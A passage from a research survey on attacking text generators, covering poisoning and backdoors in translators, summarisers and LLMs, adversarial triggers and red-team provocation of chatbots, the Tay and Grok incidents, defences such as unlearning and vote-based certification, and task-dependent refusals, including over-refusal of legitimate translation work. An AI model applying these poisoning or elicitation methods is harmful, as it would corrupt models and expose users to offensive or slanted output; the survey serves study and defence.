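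Wang and colleagues compared planting any sentences that contained the insult with planting only those where a reverse translator had left the insult out of its translation. With 1,024 planted sentences and a small training set, both methods made the model call Van Gogh a "madman" more than 90% of the time. Selection mattered more for "flat earth", raising the success rate from 2.6% to 40.1%, because both words were common in the clean data.

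With a training set of 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences, an attack using 1,024 unselected sentences about Einstein succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Repeating the trusted sentence pairs eight times in training was meant to protect the model, but attacks using selected sentences still succeeded 43% of the time. On the small training set, this defence gave partial protection but lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. An attacker doesn't need the victim's own reverse translator, since selecting sentences with Google Translate worked almost as well.

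### Whether more clean data helps

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a larger training set did not dilute the poison. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

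This seems to conflict with the thousands of pairs needed to attack "immigrants". The likely explanation is that the clean text contained thousands of correct translations of that word, but presumably no examples of the gibberish trigger. The number of planted pairs needed would then depend on how many correct examples they have to outweigh, regardless of the size of the rest of the training set. Smearing a famous person would therefore take many more planted pairs than attacking an obscure phrase of the attacker's choice.

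Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect. Both behaviours are easy for a user to notice, and the experiments didn't test whether 250 documents could make a model produce subtly slanted text or a false claim.

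### Slanted summaries

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wanted a summariser to write positive summaries of any article that mentions a chosen name. There are no flattering summaries of a new politician or product to train on, so they used an existing sentiment classifier to guide the training.

The classifier takes words as input, but picking a word from the summariser's probabilities has no gradient. The classifier therefore receives an average of its word vectors, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the summariser gives "good" a probability of 0.7 and "bad" 0.3, the classifier receives 0.7 times the vector for "good" plus 0.3 times the vector for "bad". The gradient of the classifier's loss then shows how to change the probabilities to make the summary more positive. The usual summarisation loss keeps the output close to the article, and another term discourages the slant when the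 name is absent.

They tested this on BBC news articles with BART, an encoder-decoder model with 140 million parameters. When they inserted the trigger into the articles, the share of summaries that the classifier labelled positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. ROUGE-1, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. Without the trigger, both figures stayed close to those of the original model. With 15 other triggers, including Twitter, David Attenborough and some invented names, the share labelled positive rose by between 8 and 30 percentage points.

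The slant was sometimes crude. One summary described an escaped lion as "a badass lion", yet it scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than the original model's summary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test whether readers found the slanted summaries persuasive.

Slanting translations did more visible damage than slanting summaries. BLEU fell from 39.4 to 32.1 for German to English and from 29.7 to 25.2 for Russian to English. The researchers suggest this was partly because the test sentences were short, and changing one word in a short sentence can change its whole meaning. A sentence also has fewer acceptable translations than an article has acceptable summaries, so a slanted translation is more likely to be an error.

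In these experiments the attacker controlled the training process, as someone who publishes a ready-made model would. The slant also spread through data alone, but less strongly. The researchers used the slanted model to write 79,960 summaries and added them to 204,045 genuine ones. A clean model trained on the mixture wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles with the trigger. The planted summaries made up 28% of the mixture, far more than the share needed to plant a fixed mistranslation, although the researchers did not look for the smallest share that would work.

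One way to detect a slanted model is to insert candidate names into test articles and measure how much each name changes the summaries. Among 40 company names, this method correctly identified "Twitter" as the trigger, though "Facebook" also scored high. It can't find a trigger that isn't on the list.

### Lead bias and influence functions

In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) tested two separate attacks on models that summarise several documents at once, one altering the documents and the other altering the training data.

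The attack on the input exploits lead bias, a summariser's tendency to rely on the first sentences of a document. Models learn this in training because news articles usually put the main facts first. Thota and Nilizadeh edited only the opening of the first document and measured how often its sentences still appeared in the summary. For BART on news articles, deleting characters lowered the rate from 87.4% to 17.4%. GPT-3.5 was robust to the deletions, but replacing words with lookalike characters cut its rate from 92.7% to 36.6%. Moving the first document to the end, with no edits, cut it to 21.7%. Leaving out a sentence isn't always a mistake, but the facts included in a summary shouldn't depend on the order of the documents.

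Thota and Nilizadeh attacked the training data by replacing some of the summaries, without changing the documents. The replacements were either toxic or reversed the sentiment of the originals. They used influence functions to choose which summaries to replace. This attack has no trigger and doesn't depend on lead bias.

An influence function estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the model's loss on a test example. For training example i and test example t, it is

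I(i, t) = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is a matrix describing how that gradient changes as the parameters change. In an invented case with two parameters, where H has no effect, suppose the test gradient is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (3, −1) has an influence of −5, so giving it more weight would lower the test loss. One with gradient (−1, −2) has an influence of 4 and would raise it. Examples with large values in either direction are the ones that matter most to the model's behaviour. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for models with millions of parameters, so researchers use approximations.

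Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 examples of news or scientific text and poisoned between 2.5% and 50% of them. Poisoning 5% with reversed summaries had little effect, while poisoning 30% strongly changed all three models. The poison also transferred from BART to T5. When they used BART to choose the news examples and then trained T5 on them, 23% of T5's summaries had reversed sentiment at a poisoning rate of 10%, 80% at 20%, and 94% at 50%. Poisoning with toxic summaries had a noticeable effect from a rate of about 15%.

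These rates are high, since an attacker who can rewrite a fifth of the training summaries already has a great deal of control. The main results also have no comparison with randomly chosen examples, so they don't show how much the influence functions helped.

Unexpectedly, poisoning also made the models copy sentences from the documents instead of rewriting them, starting at a poisoning rate of 7.5% for BART and 10% for the other two. The researchers did not establish why. They measured copying by how close each summary sentence's vector was to that of the most similar sentence in the documents. Sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors, so some of the "copied" sentences may be near-copies with the sentiment reversed.

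### Removing the effect of planted summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used influence functions to defend against poisoning. They reasoned that a planted example must affect the model unusually strongly for the attack to work. Their method selects the most influential fifth of the training examples and checks them for four kinds of poisoning. It then takes up to 50 training steps that raise, rather than lower, the loss on the flagged examples, stopping early if summary quality drops too far. This avoids retraining the model from scratch.

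They tested this on nine models and six collections of documents. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the method removed the planted behaviour in these shares of cases:

| Attack | Change to the training summaries | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inversion | Reversed sentiment | 82.9% |
| Toxicity | Added harmful or abusive text | 86.9% |
| Factual distortion | One altered name, date or number | 85.6% |
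| Representational bias | Skewed portrayal of a social group | 84.8% |

ROUGE-1 on clean data fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models also largely stopped copying sentences from the source.

Deleting the flagged examples and retraining the model took 18 minutes and gave 100% recovery. The new method was only slightly faster, at 14 minutes, and gave a worse result. It makes more sense for larger models, for which the researchers report that each retraining takes several hours, while each correction with the new method takes about 8 minutes after a single three-hour influence calculation.

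The recovery figures may also be somewhat too high, because similar automatic checks were used both to flag the poisoned examples and to test whether the model had recovered. Detecting a new kind of slant would require a new check. When the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence, the method found 73.8% of the poisoned examples, down from 90.4%. The paper reports recovery under such adaptive attacks as 78% to 82% in one place and 89% to 91% in another.

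Thota and Nilizadeh turned their earlier input attack into a test for poisoning that can be used when a model's training data is unavailable. They edit the opening sentences of documents and measure how much more often the summariser omits those sentences. If the omission rate rises from 10% to 40%, for example, the score is (40 − 10) / 10 = 3. Clean models scored 3.0 on average and poisoned ones scored between 8.2 and 10.9, and a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups completely.

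### A guarantee based on votes

Detection can miss a new attack, whereas a certificate limits what any attack of a given size can do. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted an existing method for classifiers. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every token. Each training example belongs to only one part, so altering it in any way can change at most one model's vote.

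Ghitu and Wicker certify validity for text generators, which means that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. The usual guarantee for classifiers is stability, which means that the winning answer can't change. Stability is the wrong guarantee for a text generator because it counts harmless changes in wording as failures, such as a switch from "You should" to "To clean" at the start of a safe answer about cleaning a kitchen surface.

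In a hypothetical vote among ten models on the first token, "You" gets five votes, "To" gets four, and "Mix", which begins an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia, gets one. By altering one training example, an attacker could move a vote from "You" to "To", which would then win by five to four, so stability fails after a single alteration. The attacker needs three alterations to make "Mix" win. Two would give "Mix" only three votes and leave "You" or "To" with at least four, while a third could bring the count to four for "Mix" and three each for "You" and "To". The first token is therefore certified against "Mix" for up to two altered examples.

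For a longer harmful phrase, the method repeats the calculation at each token, assuming that the model has already written the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker tested both guarantees on models fine-tuned to give helpful and harmless replies. With 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, the guarantees for the first token covered these shares of prompts:

| Altered training examples | First token cannot change | Chosen harmful token cannot win |
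|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 45.5% | 54.8% |

The largest test used 500 models, each fine-tuned on 100 of 50,000 examples of choosing a software tool for a task. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. The comparison does not include a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by dividing the data among many models.

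Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made the system up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Splitting the data also helped against an attack far too large for the certificate to cover. The attacker poisoned 10% of the examples so that a trigger question would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for 20 models voting. Voting may not be the main reason for the drop, because poison spread over 10% of the data would reach every part. Each of the 20 models also trained for only 250 steps, compared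 with 5,000 for the single model, so each may have learned less of the planted behaviour.

The certificate covers only the outputs the developer listed as harmful, so an attacker could look for another wording of the same advice. It also protects only against corrupted fine-tuning data; altered inputs need a different kind of certificate. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in that model, as in the experiments with 250 documents, could affect every vote.

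## Chatbots and translators pushed into offensive output

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day Tay was posting offensive messages, and the company took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was. The company had built filters and tested Tay with varied groups of users, but had overlooked this kind of attack. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive posts of its own. This account fits the common belief that Tay learned from its abusers, which Microsoft did not confirm.

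On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online (ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*, 2025). Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an update from the night before that left outdated instructions in Grok's prompt for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The instructions made Grok mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

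*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also updated Grok's published instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Either change could have contributed to the posts.

A chatbot can become offensive in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. If it learns from its users, abusive users can poison its training data, and the damage lasts until the developer repairs the model. A chatbot that repeats sentences on request can post an insult without having learned anything. A change to a chatbot's instructions can affect every reply at once, but the developer can reverse it. In a hostile conversation, the user's messages make an offensive reply more likely without changing the model or its instructions.

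Tay certainly repeated users' words and may also have learned from them. Grok's offensive posts probably resulted from both changed instructions and hostile conversations, because an instruction to mirror a post's tone does little harm if the post is polite.

### Why offensive text is available

When a language model converts its scores into probabilities, every token gets a probability above zero, so the model can always produce an insult unless the decoding step excludes it. The probability of an insult depends on the training data and the context. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) notes that raw collections of training text usually contain toxic language.

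In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) measured how training data and the preceding conversation affect how often a chatbot replies offensively. A classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies in a set of Reddit discussions as offensive. It flagged 19.3% of the replies from a model trained on Reddit text when the model continued such discussions, but only 8.1% when it continued polite conversations written by paid workers. After further training on polite conversations of this kind, the model's two figures fell to 10.0% and 1.8%.

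Even a very low rate of offensive output in ordinary use gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose a chatbot insults its user in one of every 10,000 ordinary replies, but a hostile message raises the probability to one in ten. An attacker who requests ten replies to that message then has a 65% chance of getting at least one insult.

Developers can remove offensive text before training. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues removed about 30% of the training data, and the share of flagged replies fell from 15.9% to 5.8%. But a model trained without abusive text doesn't learn how to respond to abuse, and their models often copied the user's words. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* reports that filtering also makes models worse at recognising toxic language and can remove text in minority dialects or about minority groups.

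### Triggers that work on any input

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a short phrase that would make GPT-2 generate racist text whatever the user wrote. Finding such a phrase requires access to the model's gradients, but anyone can then use it.

They adapted HotFlip by averaging the gradient over many examples. For a user's text t and a racist target text y₁, …, yₙ, the search minimises

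L = Σᵢ log(1 − P(yᵢ | trigger, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

averaged over many pairs of inputs and targets. Raising a target token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers its term from about −0.11 to −0.69. The search therefore favours phrases that make the racist texts more probable.

Wallace and colleagues searched for text that would make GPT-2 produce any output similar in content to a set of racist examples, rather than one exact sentence, because the output also has to continue the user's text. Thirty handwritten racist statements worked about as well as a large collection of racist tweets, even when the search used no sample user texts.

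The search produced a nonsense phrase of six tokens. The researchers read 100 outputs from the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) and judged that 98% were offensive or about race and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement. The same phrase produced explicit racism in 58% of outputs from a model three times the size. The phrase included a word for a racial group, but that word alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of 100 outputs.

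A similar search, using a different loss, also worked on classifiers. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. This result is not directly comparable with those for text generators, because mislabelling a review is a very different failure from generating a racist paragraph.

GPT-2 had no safety training, so these rates don't apply to current chatbots. The phrase would also be easy to detect, since ordinary users seldom write strings of unrelated word fragments.

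### Provoking a chatbot in conversation

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, looked for triggers that would fit into a normal conversation. They used DialoGPT, a chatbot model, as both attacker and victim. The attacker received a one-token trigger along with the conversation so far and generated several candidate messages. It then sent the one that toxicity classifiers rated most offensive.

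These messages had an average perplexity of about 160, compared with about 39 for DialoGPT's normal messages and 10 million for triggers made with the 2019 method. People judged about 20% of the victim's replies toxic under both attacks, so the more natural messages were not much less effective.

The messages were fluent and on topic, but not necessarily polite. Of the versions tested, the attack worked worst when the attacker sent the least offensive candidate. A filter for nonsense would miss the natural messages, but a filter for abuse could still catch many of them.

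Mehrabi and colleagues also tested a defence. When a classifier flags the chatbot's reply, the system finds the words in the user's message that led to the offensive output, hides those words from the model and generates a new reply. On GPT-2, one round reduced toxic outputs by 81% as measured by that classifier, but by only 31% and 23% as measured by two others. The 81% figure probably overstates the benefit, because the defence used the same classifier to choose which words to hide.

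Human attackers can change their approach after each reply. Xu and colleagues collected 5,784 conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies over 14 turns. The workers improved with practice and also as each conversation went on. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of safe ones. When told to ask open questions about sensitive topics rather than swear, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages but drew more unsafe replies.

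The researchers then tried two ways to make BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, safer. The first replaced the replies in offensive training examples with a suggestion to talk about something else, so that the model learned to change the subject. The second left the model unchanged and used a separate classifier, trained partly on the workers' conversations, to check the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If the classifier flagged either, the system changed the subject.

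They tested each system on 180 conversations containing attempts at provocation, with people judging the replies. In a separate test, people compared ordinary conversations with each system and with the original BlenderBot, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time:

| System | Safe replies when provoked | Preferred to original BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.4% | 23% |
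| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| BlenderBot trained to change the subject | 78.3% | 45–49%, depending on version |
| BlenderBot with separate classifier | 94.4% | 47% |

Preference did not differ significantly between the safer versions and the original BlenderBot. But a version trained to give one standard, noncommittal reply was preferred only 40% of the time, a statistically significant drop. Unlike that reply, changing the subject gives the user something new to discuss.

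The preference test is weak evidence of how the separate classifier affects difficult conversations, because the system changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies during these friendly chats. The drawback of training the model itself to change the subject is clearer, because those models did so 94% to 97% of the time when given Reddit discussions. Someone who wanted to discuss a sensitive topic seriously would find them almost useless.

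The 94.4% safety rate probably also overstates how safe the new system would be against a determined attacker, because the test conversations were fixed in advance and nobody could adapt to its replies. Some failures contained no offensive words for a classifier to detect. For example, when asked whether it would kill a person if nobody could see, the chatbot called this a tough question and said it didn't know if it could.

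### Offensive words added in translation

An attacker can make a translator turn gibberish into a threat, but translators also sometimes add offensive words to harmless sentences without any attack. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes a translator that rendered "I love being chubby" in French with a vulgar sexual word that had no counterpart in the English, and translated "gangly" into Catalan as an insult.

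Added toxicity is offensive language that appears in a translation but not in the source text. To measure it, Costa-jussà and colleagues used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. They generated the sentences by filling templates with descriptions of people, as in "I am a disabled parent". A translation counted as toxic if it contained a word from a list of offensive terms in the target language. None of the English sentences contained a listed term.

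The rate varied from 0% to 5% and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. Languages with little training data tended to have the highest rates. The maximum was 5% partly because the researchers excluded languages with higher rates, whose word lists they considered faulty.

Native speakers checked the flagged translations in several languages. All 1,827 Spanish translations were offensive, as were all but one of the 898 French ones. But 36% of the Western Persian translations and 59% of the simplified Chinese ones were false alarms, usually because a listed word also had a harmless meaning. Comparing rates between languages is therefore unreliable.

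The templates came from an existing dataset for measuring social bias. Some expressed hatred of a group without using any listed word, and these were among the most likely to produce flagged translations. An offensive translation of such a template can fairly convey the source's attitude. On a standard test set of ordinary sentences, native speakers confirmed only five toxic translations across the languages they checked.

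The causes of toxic words in translations seem to include mistranslation and hallucination. Costa-jussà and colleagues estimated how much each translated word depended on the source rather than on the words already written. About 46% of the toxic words depended strongly on the source, which suggests mistranslation, while the others were more likely to be hallucinations. The share was only modestly higher for harmless words, at about 55%.

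More recent systems also have low rates of offensive output. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on 207 languages, using a classifier instead of word lists to detect it. The classifier flagged between 0.25% and 1.10% of translations into English and at most 0.07% of translations from English. The test sentences were professionally written and deliberately inoffensive, and the researchers acknowledge that such sentences may be too mild to provoke this error. These rates therefore don't show that newer systems would do better on the 2022 templates.

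Developers can reduce added toxicity by filtering the training data. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes removing sentence pairs in which one side contains more toxic language than the other. This tended to reduce toxic words and improve translation. Changing the filter later requires retraining the model, which is slow and expensive.

Intervening during decoding requires fewer resources. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) introduces MinTox, a method that first translates normally. If the output contains a word on a toxicity list and the source contains none, MinTox translates again with that word banned from the beam search. In one example, the system had translated "stocky girl" into Spanish as "stupid girl", and MinTox replaced the Spanish word for "stupid" with the correct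 "robusta".

With a smaller NLLB model, MinTox reduced the share of flagged translations from 0.407% to 0.030% on the sentences about people. On ordinary sentences the share fell from 0.592% to 0.033%, while BLEU fell from 17.96 to 17.29. Many of the words it removed from ordinary sentences may have been harmless, because word lists give many false alarms on such text. An earlier method, *ReSeTOX* (2023), had reduced the share on the sentences about people only to 0.232%. It relied on finding a better translation among the beam search's candidates, which usually did not include a correct one.

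These rates come from the same word lists that MinTox uses to ban words, so an independent check is more informative. A native speaker examined 856 Spanish translations that the lists had flagged in the output of SeamlessM4T, a speech and text translator. The native speaker judged 826 of them offensive before MinTox and 76 afterwards. In Catalan, most of the remaining cases involved a single word. MinTox bans one sequence of tokens for the word, but the model could still produce it by splitting it into different tokens.

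MinTox was less effective for spoken translations, where it removed about a quarter to a half of added toxicity. It bans words in the text the system produces first, but does not control the later conversion to speech. It also does nothing if the source already contains an offensive word, even if the translation adds a worse one. Developers can both filter the training pairs and use MinTox during decoding, as Meta did in *Seamless* (2023).

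### What safety training changed

Developers now use example conversations and people's ratings of replies to train chatbots to decline harmful requests and stay polite when provoked. This has made offensive output rarer in ordinary use, but determined attackers can still obtain it.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measured how toxic models' replies were when testers tried to get past their safety training. Models that anyone can download and proprietary models had similar average scores. The comparison doesn't show how much safety training helped, because it doesn't include the same models without that training.

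An average score can also hide rare failures. The test measured rude or disrespectful language, so a polite reply that gave dangerous advice could receive a low score.

Safety training does not protect every task equally. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, collected 6,985 harmful documents, on subjects such as tax fraud and manipulating children, by attacking two language models. They then gave the documents to Llama 2 chat models with ordinary requests, and recorded how often the models carried out the task instead of refusing:

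| Task | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 26.0% | 28.5% |
| Identify the sentiment | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| Correct the capital letters | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Answer a question about the document | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| Choose the topic from a list | 12.7% | 16.6% |
| Translate into Chinese | 7.7% | 10.5% |

The smaller model complied more than three times as often when asked to summarise the documents as when asked to translate them. The gap was even wider for the thousand most toxic documents, where it complied with 17.4% of summarisation requests and 2.3% of translation requests. Google's Gemini Pro summarised 28 of 100 documents and translated 4.

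The harmfulness of the output did not fully explain the refusals. The smaller model corrected the capital letters in a document about twice as often as it translated one, even though the corrected version reproduces the whole document. It also refused to choose a topic from a list more often than it refused to write a summary, although a topic label reveals almost nothing harmful.

Fu and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models to help with many kinds of task but focused safety training on answering questions. The models were also less likely to refuse to summarise longer documents, perhaps because safety training used mostly short texts. These explanations don't fully account for the results, because translation is also a common task yet had the most refusals. The uneven protection is itself a weakness, because performing one task can make a model more likely to perform another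 later in the same conversation.

Translation and summarisation models sometimes need to reproduce offensive or dangerous content, so refusing to process a harmful document can fail the user. For example, a moderator may need an exact translation of a threat, and a police officer may need a summary of a fraud manual.

All the models in this comparison date from 2023. No published study appears to have repeated it on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still refuse to translate harmful documents more often than they refuse to summarise them.

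## Whether generators are easier to attack than classifiers

Cheng and colleagues concluded that translators and summarisers are harder to attack than image classifiers, although their own attacks usually succeeded. They argue that text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't make the tiny changes that fool an image classifier, and a person can see even a one-word edit. An attacker who wants a generator to produce one particular sentence also has to single it out from an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, whereas an image classifier has ten labels for handwritten digits or a thousand for photographs. They add that a generator may be unable to write some sentences at all.

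Discrete input doesn't distinguish generators from classifiers, because text classifiers have it too. It gives them little protection, as TextFooler's success against a sentiment classifier showed. Comparing a text generator with an image classifier changes both the input and the output, so it can't show which difference matters. Cheng and colleagues also didn't attack any classifiers themselves. A visible edit reveals an attack only if somebody looks for it. When an attacker writes a whole email, there is no original to compare it with, and the reader of a translation or summary may never look at the source.

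The second premise is true when an attacker needs an exact sentence, but attackers seldom do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of 20 tokens, and only one of them would satisfy an attacker who needs an exact output. But about one in 2,500 of those outputs contains a given token, and a huge number of texts would satisfy an attacker who wants an insult or a wrong dose. These counts are a crude guide because a model gives most of the sequences almost no probability, but a larger output space still contains more harmful texts as well as more harmless ones.

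### The same model with and without a list of labels

A fairer test of the second premise keeps the input and the model the same and changes only the output. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* with OPT, a family of open language models. One version of each model had a final layer with two outputs, positive and negative, while the other wrote the label as text, choosing from its whole vocabulary. They then attacked both versions by replacing words in film reviews with words of similar meaning.

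At 125 million parameters, the attack changed 31.5% of correct answers for the version with two outputs and 23.0% for the version that wrote its answer. From 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, the two rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. A large vocabulary therefore seems to help small models a little and larger ones hardly at all. The gap in small models may itself come from the attack, whose search method Yang and colleagues think works especially well on a final classification layer. Both versions were still doing classification, so the experiment can't show what happens when the output is a paragraph.

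### Translators that fail gradually

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that modern translators are "only slightly vulnerable". They attacked Marian and mBART50 models and, like Michel and colleagues, compared the damage on both sides. They measured how similar the edited source was to the original and how similar the new translation was to the old one, then subtracted the second figure from the first. A result of zero means that the translation changed only as much as the source did. The most effective version of each attack gave these differences:

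| Similarity score | Attack on predicted BLEU | Gradient word swaps | Typos and random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| chrF | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Sentence vectors | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore (word vectors) | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The crude typo attack did the most damage. By the two scores that compare vectors meant to capture meaning, the translations changed about as much as the sources. In one example, the gradient attack turned "gallon" into the non-word "ormoneon", and the Russian translation had cars driving many more miles "to the hormone". A sentence corrupted in this way is hard to translate well.

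These are averages of automatic scores, which can fail to detect a reversed meaning. Burnyshev and colleagues contrast their results with the "drastic performance drops" of classifiers, but they did not attack any classifiers. The failures are also measured on different scales, since a translation can be 10% worse but a label is either right or wrong. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" in a film review changed the label completely, though it barely altered the source. Damage to a translation looks gradual partly because the score counts every word, including the many that don't matter.

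### What a long enough prompt can do

Some theoretical work suggests the opposite. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's probabilities as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

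P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has written a prompt. After a prompt s, its weight becomes

αP₋(s) / ( αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s) )

A prompt that P₋ is much more likely to generate than P₊ is therefore shifts the model towards P₋. The proof builds such a prompt from sentences that P₋ would generate.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. The bad component's average score must be at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. And when P₋ writes a text, the logarithm of each new sentence's probability must be higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β on average, however long the text already is. Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

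(1/β) × ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

If α is one in a million, β is 3 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 5.8, so six sentences are enough. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about 20, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only two or three sentences.

Common safeguards make the attacker use a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the developer puts safety instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt has to grow roughly in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the chatbot's own polite replies. If the system generates n replies and picks the best behaved, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, or about 1.5 more in the example when n is 100.

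Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't extract its bad component, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used the copy's sentences as prompts. Using values fitted to the experiment, they predicted that the original model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, close to what they observed. The model's default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was about five times higher than in the same model before safety training, so they conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

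The assumption about β is the easiest to doubt, because developers train chatbots on conversations in which a hostile message gets a polite refusal. Hostile messages are therefore common in the well-behaved component too, and adding more of them may shift the weights very little. The experiment supports the assumption for one older model and for mild behaviours such as disagreeableness, which is weak evidence about how a current chatbot responds to dangerous requests.

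### Which next words an attacker can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a short prompt can control a model's output. They call a token reachable from a passage if putting some prompt of at most k tokens before the passage makes that token the model's most probable next one. They searched for prompts of four or more tokens using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a later method related to HotFlip.

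One study took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and tested which next tokens a model could be made to produce by adding a prompt of up to ten tokens. The actual next token was reachable more than 97% of the time in all three models tested, which had 7 to 40 billion parameters. The 75 tokens that a model itself ranked highest were reachable at least 85% of the time. When the study chose targets evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least probable, only 46% were reachable in Falcon-7b.

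That last figure gives some support to the claim that particular outputs are hard to produce, but it is a lower limit because a search can miss a prompt that exists. The model's ranking was also a poor guide to difficulty. Among the tokens the search reached, improbable ones needed prompts about as long as probable ones did, and some of the least probable needed prompts of four tokens or fewer.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that if the passage alone puts a single attention layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. The distance a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k. A whole model has many such layers with other calculations in between, so the proof doesn't identify any sentence that a chatbot cannot write. The experiments covered only one output token with greedy decoding. A prompt that produces the right first word may produce the wrong second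 one, so the 97% can't be extended to sentences.

Both results cover only the text that a model writes, but a complete product can also have a separate filter that withholds that text or rejects the prompt. Choosing the best of n replies is not such a filter, because the system still has to show one of them. In both results, the attacker can also write any prompt, while most attacks on classifiers and translators must preserve the meaning of the input. Without that limit, writing a negative review to get a negative label would count as an attack on a sentiment classifier. The results therefore show that prompts strongly influence generators, but they can't show that generators are easier to attack than classifiers.

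### Model size, computing power and adversarial training

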